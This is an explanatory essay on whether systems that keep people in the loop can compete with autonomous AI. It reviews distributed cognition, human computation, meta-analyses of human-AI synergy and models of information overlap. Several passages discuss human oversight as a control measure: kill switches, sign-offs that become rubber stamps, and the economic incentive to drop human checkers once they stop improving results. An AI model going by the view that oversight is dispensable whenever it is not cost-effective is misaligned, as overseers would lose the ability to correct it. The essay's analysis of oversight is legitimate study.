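# Can systems that depend on human thinking compete with autonomous AI?

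## What it means to keep people as necessary parts of a thinking system

Distributed cognition is thinking carried out by a system of people, tools and records, with no single member doing the whole task. The crew in an airliner's cockpit think this way, and so do the volunteers who write Wikipedia. Over the past decade, several researchers have proposed building very capable problem-solving systems this way from large numbers of people and computers, and some of them argue that this would be safer than building autonomous AI. The proposal assumes that such systems could compete with autonomous AI in quality, speed and cost, which is a separate question from whether they would be safer.

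### Fixing a ship's position

The standard example of distributed cognition comes from *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. He boarded a US Navy ship in the 1980s to study how individual sailors think, and realised only after his first period at sea how much of the thinking was spread across the team.

Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how a navigation team tracked the position of a ship, which Hutchins calls the Palau, as it came through San Diego harbour. Up to ten people repeated a cycle of measurements and plotting about every three minutes. On a signal over the intercom, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sighted three landmarks through alidades, telescopic sights that show a compass bearing. They read the bearings to a recorder on the bridge, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud. A plotter drew the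 three lines on the chart, and the ship lay inside the small triangle where they crossed. The team occasionally compared the result with radar and satellite readings. Meanwhile, another sailor measured the depth of the water. The navigator and an assistant supervised, but nobody was aware of everything that was going on.

*Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, by the philosopher Olle Blomberg, quotes Hutchins as writing that each step is trivial for the person who performs it, and that the steps in the right order compute the ship's position. A group can therefore have abilities that nobody could predict from knowing its members individually. But Hutchins warned that two heads are sometimes no better than one, and in his computer simulations more communication did not always help.

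Philosophers dispute whether a navigation team literally thinks. Some critics Blomberg discusses grant that it computes but deny that it has any sort of mind. The dispute matters little for competition with AI, because anyone who needs a ship's position just wants the position. It matters more that the steps are trivial, because engineers can hand trivial steps to a machine. A satellite receiver gives a position without any bearing takers. Christine Halverson, a former student of Hutchins, wrote that the systems the theory covers usually include individuals but need not. So the theory alone gives no reason to expect people to remain in these systems. A better reason might be that when a major piece of equipment failed, the crew reorganised the work among themselves and soon had a new routine.

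### Symbiosis and human computation

Engineers were planning partnerships of this sort well before Hutchins went to sea. The title of J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) comes from biology, where a fig tree needs a certain insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food. Licklider, a psychologist, had tried to track his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, converting other people's figures and plotting graphs. He thought computers could take over this work, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare situations that nobody had programmed for.

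Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, after "a fairly long interim" of joint work. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do militarily significant thinking by 1980, which left perhaps fifteen years to enjoy the partnership, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He refused to call it symbiosis when designers had meant a system to be fully automatic and the remaining people did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. In 1960 the computer was too fast and too expensive to keep waiting for one person, but now the person's time costs more than the computer's.

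Human computation, the field that grew up in the 2000s around the computer scientist Luis von Ahn, looks like the arrangement that Licklider refused to call symbiosis. Its practitioners split a problem into parts, send some of them to many people, and combine the answers by computer. In the abstract of a talk on *Human Computation*, von Ahn compared the 7 million human-hours it took to build the Empire State Building with the billions that people spend each year on computer solitaire, and proposed putting some of those billions to use. His best-known device was reCAPTCHA, a box in which web users typed distorted text to prove they were human. In doing so, they transcribed words that scanning software had failed to read in old books and newspapers.

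*Human Computation*, a 2011 textbook by Law and von Ahn, defines its subject as computation that people carry out by following explicit instructions. It traces the practice back to the days when "computer" was a job title, and to projects such as one in 1938 that employed more than 450 people with no mathematical skill to calculate tables. People may perform the basic operations, control which operation comes next, or even write the program. Someone who merely carries a sensor around does not count, because that person has no conscious role in determining the outcome. But the book also ties the field to problems that *existing* AI cannot solve, so the field's scope changes as AI improves. Its examples were object recognition, translation and protein folding, all of which machines now do routinely. Its open research questions included which tasks machines could do well enough to eliminate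 the need for people.

### The 2016 proposal and its successors

Pietro Michelucci, director of the Human Computation Institute, and Janis Dickinson, who ran citizen science at Cornell's ornithology laboratory, made an ambitious case for combining human and machine thinking in *The power of crowds*, published in *Science* in January 2016. The abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Human-Machine Superintelligence Can Solve the World’s Most Dire Problems*, describes systems that combine the strengths of people and computers to do what neither can do alone. Most such systems at the time gave people tiny tasks. EyeWire's 165,000 volunteers, for instance, analysed images to help map the neurons of the retina. Michelucci and Dickinson called microtasking alone "inadequate for addressing wicked problems", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can humans and machines work together to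 tackle 'wicked' challenges?*. By wicked problems they meant those like climate change and war, where several systems interact and a remedy for one part has side effects in another.

Michelucci described how a larger system would work in an interview for Live Science's *Computers Plus Crowds Could Tackle World's Toughest Problems*. Sensors would supply live data to a detailed simulation of the world, and doctors, mechanics and farmers would add what they know. The crowd would then work on problems in rounds. A hundred people might divide "halt climate change" into biological and physical solutions. The computer would send each proposal to another hundred people for rating, and a further hundred would break the ideas down again or suggest something specific, such as painting roofs white. Michelucci and his co-author admitted that much was missing. In most existing projects, a small minority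 of participants did most of the work, and the two worried that contributors might be exploited.

Michelucci also made a safety argument, telling Live Science that with people integral to the system, "we can better ensure that we remain in control". *'Human Computation' Could Save the World Without the Risks of AI*, by Victoria Turk, reports his motto, "always build in a kill switch", and his view that people should stay in charge of the overall goals. It also reports the article's warning that malicious people could use such systems to incite panic or manipulate behaviour, so the article's authors did not assume that human involvement guarantees good conduct.

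Michelucci described human computation to Turk as a kind of cheating at artificial intelligence, in which you take an AI algorithm, find the step the computer cannot do, and give that step to a person. This only makes sense while such steps exist. *A U.S. Research Roadmap for Human Computation* (Michelucci, Shanley and colleagues, 2015) started from the premise that nobody knew how to build machines with the critical cognitive abilities that important human problems demand, which was reasonable at the time. One project in the roadmap already allowed for that premise to fail. In a game called UpRiver, people living on flood plains would text in river levels and compete to forecast them. Once the data had produced a good enough model, the model would join the game as a player named Mike, and people who saw Mike do well would learn to trust its flood warnings. People would keep submitting forecasts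 and earn a point for beating Mike, but the designers expected Mike to usually be accurate.

Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, makes a similar promise for what he calls collective superintelligence. Writing in VentureBeat, he worried that methods for giving an AI human values offer a false sense of security, because nobody can predict how long they will work. He argued that a superintelligence made of connected people would have those values from the start. Conversation goes best in groups of four to seven, so his company's software splits a large crowd into many small chat rooms and puts an AI agent in each one. Each agent picks out the main points of its room's discussion and passes them to agents in other rooms, which raise them there.

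In *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024), Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues gave a standard visual reasoning test to groups of about 35 people connected in this way. The groups averaged 80.5% correct. People working alone averaged 45.7%, and a simulated vote among them reached 64.1%, so the method seems to add something beyond voting. The agents contributed no content. Nearly every comparison here is with other people, except for an earlier trial in which a connected crowd and ChatGPT both guessed the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. The crowd was out by 12% and ChatGPT by 42%, but the trial used only one photograph and a model that has long since been replaced.

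By November 2026 the company's agents were also supplying content. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, including Rosenberg, 2026) reports a trial in which groups of four or five baseball fans forecast games in four and a half minutes of chat. In half the trials an agent followed the discussion, looked for gaps in what the group knew, searched the web and offered facts. Groups with an agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without one. The agent made no reliable difference to forecasts of the total number of runs. No AI forecast the same games alone, so the trial doesn't show whether the fans added anything to what the agent could have done without them.

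Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in two talks in late 2025 that superintelligence already exists in corporations, democracies, religions and markets, since each can do things no individual can. "We are the superintelligence", he said in the talk covered by Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. He added that they also become less useful, because they no longer fit into how people produce things. His model was the Japanese factory after the Second World War, where line workers who received well-chosen information about the whole process found ways to improve their own part of it.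 He wants AI to help societies think together in the same way.

Weyl's claim about danger and his claim about usefulness need different evidence. The abstract in Harvard Law School's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025) mentions the "disappointing real-world performance" of artificial superintelligence, a claim that a year of progress could overturn. The argument from institutions also has a gap, because if organisation is what makes a corporation cleverer than its staff, the staff need not be human. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialisation, and treats large collectives of AI agents as a plausible route to superintelligence for the same reasons. Thomas Malone, who founded MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, was more careful in 2018. He proposed putting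 "computers in the group" during the long period before machines had general intelligence, with people supplying it in the meantime.

### Doing, checking and deciding

A person can take part in such a system by doing some of the work, by checking it, or by deciding what it is for. On the Palau, the bearing takers did some of the work, the navigator checked it, and whoever ordered the ship into San Diego decided its purpose. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these roles, which makes the proposal look stronger than it is.

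An autonomous AI system carries a task from instruction to result with no human step in between. A person still gives the instruction, which at least on paper satisfies Michelucci's wish that the goals stay with people. In a human-in-the-loop system, people also do or check some of the work as a normal part of the run. The claim that crowds and computers can solve what neither could solve alone is about people doing the work, while the claim about staying in control is mostly about people checking and deciding. A kill switch, for example, needs only someone who is watching and knows when to press it.

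A human step is a *necessary human part* if removing it makes the result worse at the same total cost and time. Suppose a firm spends $100 on a market report, $40 of it on AI and $60 on an editor who takes a day. To test whether the editor is necessary, the firm should compare the edited report with one made by spending the $60 and the day on more AI work instead, perhaps on extra drafts or a second model that looks for errors in the first. Comparing the edited report with the $40 draft would overstate the editor's contribution, because the draft took less money and time. If the AI-only report made with the full budget and time is at least as good as the edited one, the editor was not a necessary part, even if all his corrections were right.

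The test works for doing and checking the work, but not for deciding its purpose, because nobody can call one version of the report worse than another until someone has settled what the report is for. The test also bears indirectly on safety, because an operator who removes people who are necessary gets a worse product, and so has a selfish reason to keep them. Once people are no longer necessary, that reason is gone, and a competitor who drops them saves money.

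Autonomous systems can quickly do more without people than they could before. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% on monitoring training runs to 25% on writing the code that serves models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that both models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network without human help in every completed run, although nobody was defending it and a setup error had given them extra access. In mathematics, an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a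 day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reported that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People and AI still share much other work. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising.

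### The case for competitiveness

Nobody in this literature sets out the full argument that systems with people in them can compete with systems like these. It seems to need four premises:

1. People and AI together can beat either alone.
2. This stays true as AI improves.
3. The gain exceeds the cost and delay of using people.
4. Where it does not, rules or choices can still keep people in the process.

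Someone who accepts the first three believes that people are necessary parts of the system and will remain so. The last is a fallback in case people are not necessary, and accepting it means giving up the claim that they improve the result.

To find out whether a team beats both its members, an experimenter has to test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same tasks. Many experiments, like the baseball one, leave out the AI alone. Those experiments can detect augmentation, where the person does better with AI than without it, but not synergy, where the pair also does better than the AI alone.

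Whether an advantage lasts is harder to study, because it takes a long record of one task while the machines improve. Chess has such a record from "centaur" teams, in which a person makes the final choice of move with the help of chess programs. Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify photographs of galaxies, has one too. Theory also helps. A person can correct an AI only by knowing or noticing something the AI missed, so one can work out how much the person can still correct as the AI learns more of what the person knows.

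The evidence on cost and delay includes what a label costs from a paid worker and from a model, and how long finished code or a proof waits for someone to read it. Economists also argue from comparative advantage that people might still earn a wage even if machines were better at everything. That argument bears on whether anyone would hire people, which is a different question from whether their step makes the product better.

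Evidence on the rules and choices that keep people in a system comes from laws that require a human decision, customers who prefer human work and will pay for it, and records of how often a required sign-off changes the result. If a sign-off almost never changes the result, it is rubber-stamp approval, and the work is no better than an autonomous system's but takes longer and costs more.

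## Synergy: when a person and an AI together beat both alone

Augmentation, where people do better with an AI than without it, is easy to mistake for synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time with advice from an AI. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so a booking site would have done better to use it without people.

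The improvement from 55% to 69% would be the same whether the AI alone scored 60% or 99%. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is still worth measuring where law or ethics rules out full automation. In other cases, they write, most people assume a team should beat both its members, because "otherwise, they would just use the best of the two".

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 separate comparisons. One of the colleagues was Thomas Malone, who wanted to put computers in the group, so the team had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

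The experiments used different tasks and scales, so the researchers converted every result into a common unit, Hedges' *g*. To calculate it, you subtract the baseline's average score from the team's and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. A small correction then offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the effect. If people average 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a team with a *g* of 0.5 averages 65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

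On average, the teams showed substantial augmentation, outperforming people alone with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever member was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

This average covers two very different groups. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the team fell well short of it (*g* = −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues found both results using the same experimental design and an AI of the same accuracy. Their volunteers were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews, so the team was less accurate than the AI alone. People alone classified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%.

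In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. It may also matter that the person starts from their own answer. If they are better at the task than the AI, any sensible use of its advice puts the team ahead of both, but if the AI is better, they have to make up the whole gap before the team gains anything. Either explanation weakens the case that synergy will last, because each time AI overtakes people at another task, that task moves from the group with gains to the group with losses.

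The type of task also mattered. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, *g* was −0.27. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it was +0.19. Only 34 of the comparisons involved creation, too few to rule out an effect of zero, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides naturally because it mixes a few steps that need human insight with a lot of routine filling-in. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, which could also be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, though many researchers had hoped it would help.

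Most of these systems were simple classifiers that predate today's models, and results varied greatly between experiments. The researchers also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, which are the tasks Michelucci and Dickinson had in mind. Average accuracy gives every error the same weight, but a radiologist who lowers the average slightly may be worth keeping if they catch a few disastrous mistakes.

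### The same comparison with generative AI

These results come from older systems, so there would be good reason to set them aside if newer systems gave a different answer. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise in October 2026 for generative AI only, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The new collection has 420 papers and hardly overlaps with the old one.

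The result was much the same. Teams beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments, and it comes from only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that included the AI alone. The margins of error are too wide to show whether synergy has become rarer since the first review.

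Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That fits the earlier hint, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways. They also included only peer-reviewed papers. Because such papers are slow to appear, few of the experiments can have used the models of late 2026.

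### When overruling the AI pays

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) explains how a particular team wins or loses, which averages over hundreds of experiments don't. It covers questions with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows an injury. The person gives a first answer, the AI gives its own, and someone makes a final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. The table describes the patterns and gives their counts from two of the seven clinical studies the paper examines.

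| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | A shared error stood | 82 | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | The person dropped a shared error | 1 | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | The person wrongly overruled the AI | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | The AI corrected the person | 46 | 827 |
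| right | wrong | wrong | The AI misled the person | 21 | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | The person rightly overruled the AI | 202 | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | The person dropped a shared right answer | 11 | 173 |
| right | right | right | A shared right answer stood | 947 | 6,464 |

Suppose that the final decision respects *agreement*: whenever the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer stands. Then the team can differ from the AI only where the person overrules it. Each rightful overruling adds one correct decision to the AI's total and each wrongful one takes one away, so

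team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases rightly overruled − share of cases wrongly overruled.

The team therefore beats the AI exactly when, in cases where the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. This condition is called *human correction*. If the AI is more accurate than the person, a team that beats the AI also beats the person, so under agreement, human correction is necessary and sufficient for synergy. If the person is more accurate, the necessary and sufficient condition is instead what Campagner and colleagues call *algorithmic correction*, which holds when the person is wrong more often than right in cases where the final decision follows the AI against the person.

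The theorem is little more than arithmetic, but it shows what to measure. To find out whether its doctors improve on a stronger AI, a hospital can look only at the cases where they overrule it and count how often the doctors were right and how often the AI was.

In the knee study, 12 radiologists judged MRI scans with suggestions from a simulated AI. The AI alone was right 80% of the time and the radiologists alone 76%, so the team could beat the AI only if the radiologists corrected more of its errors than they introduced. They overruled it rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. They also changed 11 answers that both they and the AI had got right, and corrected only one that both had got wrong. Over 1,548 decisions, the team got 46 fewer right than the AI would have alone. Its score was 77%, slightly better than the radiologists' own.

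The colorectal data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips with the help of a real AI tool. They overruled the AI rightly 954 times and wrongly only 251 times, and the team scored 80%, against 73% for the AI alone. But the endoscopists alone had scored 77%, so synergy depended on how much they gained by deferring to the AI. Deferring corrected 827 of their answers and made 540 wrong, a net gain of 287 correct decisions. They also changed 418 answers on which they and the AI had agreed, which broke the agreement condition and added a net 72 correct decisions. A more general theorem in the paper covers such cases by counting these changes too. The team's advantage over the endoscopists alone was a little over three percentage points,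 about half its advantage over the AI.

The team in the knee study failed even though it had more to gain. Either the radiologist or the AI was initially right in 95% of cases, compared with 87% in the colorectal study. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proposes judging teams by a stricter standard, the better of the two answers in every case. He proves that a team that only chooses between its members' answers can never beat this standard, however well it chooses. The standard is a good measure of wasted potential, but it is too strict for judging whether a team can compete, because the team only has to beat the AI that a customer could use instead.

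### Automation bias and the dominance trap

Synergy appeared in three of the seven clinical studies, those in which people were more accurate than the AI at the start. The AI was more accurate in the other four. Campagner and colleagues call this the *dominance trap*. They argue that a strong AI discourages people from intervening, so nobody catches its errors. This resembles *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own correct judgement.

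The counts fit the pattern, but they don't support the explanation that people stopped standing up to the AI. If people had, they would often have abandoned right answers when the AI was wrong. In the four failures, they did so in only 9% to 15% of the cases where they could have, compared with 10%, 22% and 36% in the three successes. The failing teams were hurt by people keeping their own wrong answers. When the radiologist was wrong about a knee and the AI was right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer 84% of the time.

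A simpler explanation is that a stronger AI is right in most disagreements, so people who usually stick to their first answer will usually do worse as a result. In the knee study, the AI was right in 284 disagreements and the radiologists in 223. The radiologists wrongly overruled the AI 238 times, and the team would have come out ahead if they had given way in 47 of those cases. With only seven studies, other explanations can't be ruled out. For instance, all four failures used a simulated AI, while two of the three successes used a real one.

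Automation bias does occur in other settings. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience only partly protected the radiologists. Another experiment, by Dell'Acqua, comes closer to a true dominance trap. Recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

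People also trust modern systems too little. Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, hardly better than the 74% of doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access mostly failed to use its better answers. Telling people to trust the AI more would have helped these doctors but harmed the mammogram readers. Both groups needed a way to judge when to trust it.

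### Why confidence is not enough

Following whoever is more confident is not a reliable remedy, even when both members report their confidence honestly. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that each member is *calibrated*, so that among all the cases to which a member gives an 80% chance, 80% turn out that way. Even then, any fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or a no does worse than the less accurate member in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same member.

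A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a doctor and an AI diagnose the same 100 patients:

- In 60 cases both are 80% sure, and both are right.
- In 10 cases both are 60% sure, and both are wrong.
- In 15 cases the doctor is 80% sure and wrong, while the AI is 60% sure and right.
- In 15 cases the AI is 80% sure and wrong, while the doctor is 60% sure and right.

Each member is right in 75 of 100 cases. Each is also calibrated, with 60 right out of the 75 cases where it is 80% confident and 15 right out of the 25 where it is 60% confident. Yet a team that follows the more confident member gets 60 right, while one that follows the *less* confident member gets 90. The team couldn't know this from the accuracy figures or the confidence scores, and would need a record of who had been right when the two disagreed.

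The theorem's one exception is deferring to a calibrated member who is completely certain, since that member is never wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which one member decides and the other steps in only to stop obvious errors. They also suggest choosing members whose errors are independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI, or using past cases to learn where each member does better. The theorem also doesn't apply to a doctor who knows something about a particular patient, since she isn't applying a fixed rule to two probabilities. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases, because a formula that predicts very well who will go to the cinema tonight can be wrong about a man who broke his leg this morning.

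In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study how different the two members' errors need to be for a team to beat both. They measure error correlation, which is high when the person and the AI tend to fail on the same cases. In their model, once the correlation passes a threshold, no rule that uses only the two answers and the two confidence scores can beat the better member. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the pairs that could gain, the gain was larger when one member was much better than the other at judging when it was right.

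The threshold is of limited use because the formula is exact only for members who do barely better than guessing, and the paper is inconsistent about accurate members. The threshold rises with accuracy in the simple version of the formula but falls in the commentary. The general point still holds. A person who makes the same mistakes as the AI cannot correct it, which becomes a problem if models keep learning what people know.

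### Whether better interaction restores synergy

All of these limits apply to people who receive a suggestion and then accept or reject it. Several researchers reply that this is a poor way to work together, and that the disappointing averages reflect how the studies were designed. Campagner and colleagues recommend training people on examples of the AI's errors, drawing attention to cases where the AI is unsure, and having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Committing first cannot be enough by itself, because people already did so in all seven of their clinical studies and four still failed.

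Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 review to see how much chance participants had to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy was positive (*g* = 0.30) when people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, but clearly negative (*g* = −0.31) when they got explanations without feedback. An explanation may make an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people can only learn to tell the difference if they find out which answers were correct.

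This is a plausible reply to the pessimistic averages, but the evidence is weak. The positive figure comes from 24 comparisons, and its margin of error includes zero. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment in the set varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. In three of the studies, they could follow people from case to case, and they found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals. This learning would stop people from making a strong AI's results worse, but they would also have to learn where the AI fails in order to beat it.

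Conversation is a bigger change than feedback, because the person and the AI can reach an answer that neither gave at first. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. This synergy is unexpected given the 2024 review, because the AI was stronger than the average person. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39% alone, raised people's results by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the model could not solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers.

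Riedl and Weidmann also applied this analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received one-way advice with explanations. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The two experiments used different tasks and different AI systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue. But in the conversation experiment, people who were good at working out what the AI knew gained the most, though they were no better than others at solving problems alone. This suggests that working out what an AI knows is a skill that people could learn and employers could select for.

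The GPT-4o experiment is the best evidence here that a person can add something to a stronger AI, but newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o. A person can add little to a model that already answers nearly all such questions correctly, however good the conversation. The test also favored the team. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that the usual definition of synergy ignores both the size of the gain and the effort it takes to get it. By that definition, a team that beats the AI by one question in a thousand counts as a success, even if the person spent an hour on each question. To show that the people in the experiment were necessary, someone would have to test GPT-4o alone with the same extra time and money.

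## Information overlap: why a better AI can make the person redundant

A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever can correct an AI that has only the X-ray. If the hospital gives the AI the patient's notes as well, the radiologist has one less thing to add. A person's contribution can therefore shrink even if they get no worse at the job. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this effect mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

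### Cues, precision and overlap

In the model, a person has to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how far a disease has advanced. There are many small *cues* about it, each slightly wrong in its own way. The person has some of these cues and the AI has others. The person and the AI each average their own cues into an estimate, and the person makes the final estimate after seeing the AI's.

*Precision* measures how good an estimate is. It equals one divided by the variance of the estimate's errors, so an error variance of 0.5 gives a precision of 2. Two independent estimates with precisions of 2 and 3 can be combined into one with a precision of 5, because precisions add. Every cue adds the same amount, so an AI with twice as many cues gets twice as much precision from them. There is also a *prior precision*, which is the precision of the guess anyone could make without cues, for instance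 from how common the disease is.

*Information overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Suppose the person has 200 cues and the AI could get 800, including all of the person's. If the AI picks up cues from its 800 at random, about a quarter of the cues it has will also be the person's, so overlap stays near 0.25 as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues prove this for large numbers of cues and treat overlap as a property of the field of work that changes little from one generation of AI to the next.

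A person can become redundant as the AI improves, even if the fraction of the AI's cues that they share stays constant. Suppose the person has 200 cues and always shares a quarter of the AI's. An AI with 400 cues shares 100 with the person, who has another 100 that it lacks. An AI with 700 shares 175, which leaves the person only 25 to contribute. An AI with 800 shares all 200, so the person has nothing left to add.

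### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI help on a person's accuracy into two parts:

gain from AI help = value of the new information − penalty for misusing it

The value of the new information is how much the AI's estimate would help an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how much of that estimate is based on evidence the person already has. The penalty measures how far the person's actual estimates are from the ideal reasoner's. The value is never negative, because an ideal reasoner can always ignore the AI. AI help does harm only when the penalty is larger than the value.

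The misuse they study is *correlation neglect*, which means treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it partly rests on the same cues as one's own. In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. When only one opinion is available and it is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5%. When both are positive and rest on independent evidence, it is 83%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second opinion adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%, although a doctor who neglects correlation will believe it is 83%.

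Professional radiologists seem to make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Accuracy was measured by agreement with a panel of five specialists. The AI, which had only the X-rays, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them less accurate when it was unsure. In the statistical model that fitted best, radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own and also gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people similarly favour their own first assessment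 when the AI gives its advice in words.

The radiologists could have made the diagnoses slightly more accurate. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1, the AI scored 0.85 and an ideal combination of the two would have scored 0.88. Because the radiologists combined the evidence badly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should usually leave each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. If missed diagnoses are serious enough, radiologists would still take part in about half the cases.

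### A worked crossover

The numbers in this example are invented, but the formulas come from Amin and colleagues. The prior precision is 1, the person's precision is 2 and the overlap is 0.25. The AI's precision is *a*, so the three precisions sum to *T* = 3 + *a*.

A person who neglects correlation weights each source by its precision, giving the AI's estimate a weight of *a*/*T* and their own 2/*T*. If the errors were independent, the expected squared error would be 1/*T*. But the shared cues put the same errors into both estimates, where they cannot cancel out, and this adds 2 × overlap × *a*/*T*². The expected losses are therefore:

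person with AI = (*T* + 2 × 0.25 × *a*) / *T*²

AI alone = 1 / (1 + *a*)

The person alone has a loss of 0.333. The table compares the other possibilities, and lower is better.

| AI's precision | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting correlation | Person with AI, combining ideally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.279 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.179 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.124 |
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.124 | 0.111 |

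A person working with the AI does better than the AI alone when the AI's precision is 4 but worse when it is 7, with the crossover at about 5.3. The person's results keep improving as the AI does, but the AI's results improve faster. At a precision of 7, the AI already has seven-eighths of the person's cues. An ideal reasoner would give the person's estimate a weight of only 4%, but a person who neglects the correlation between the two estimates gives it 20%.

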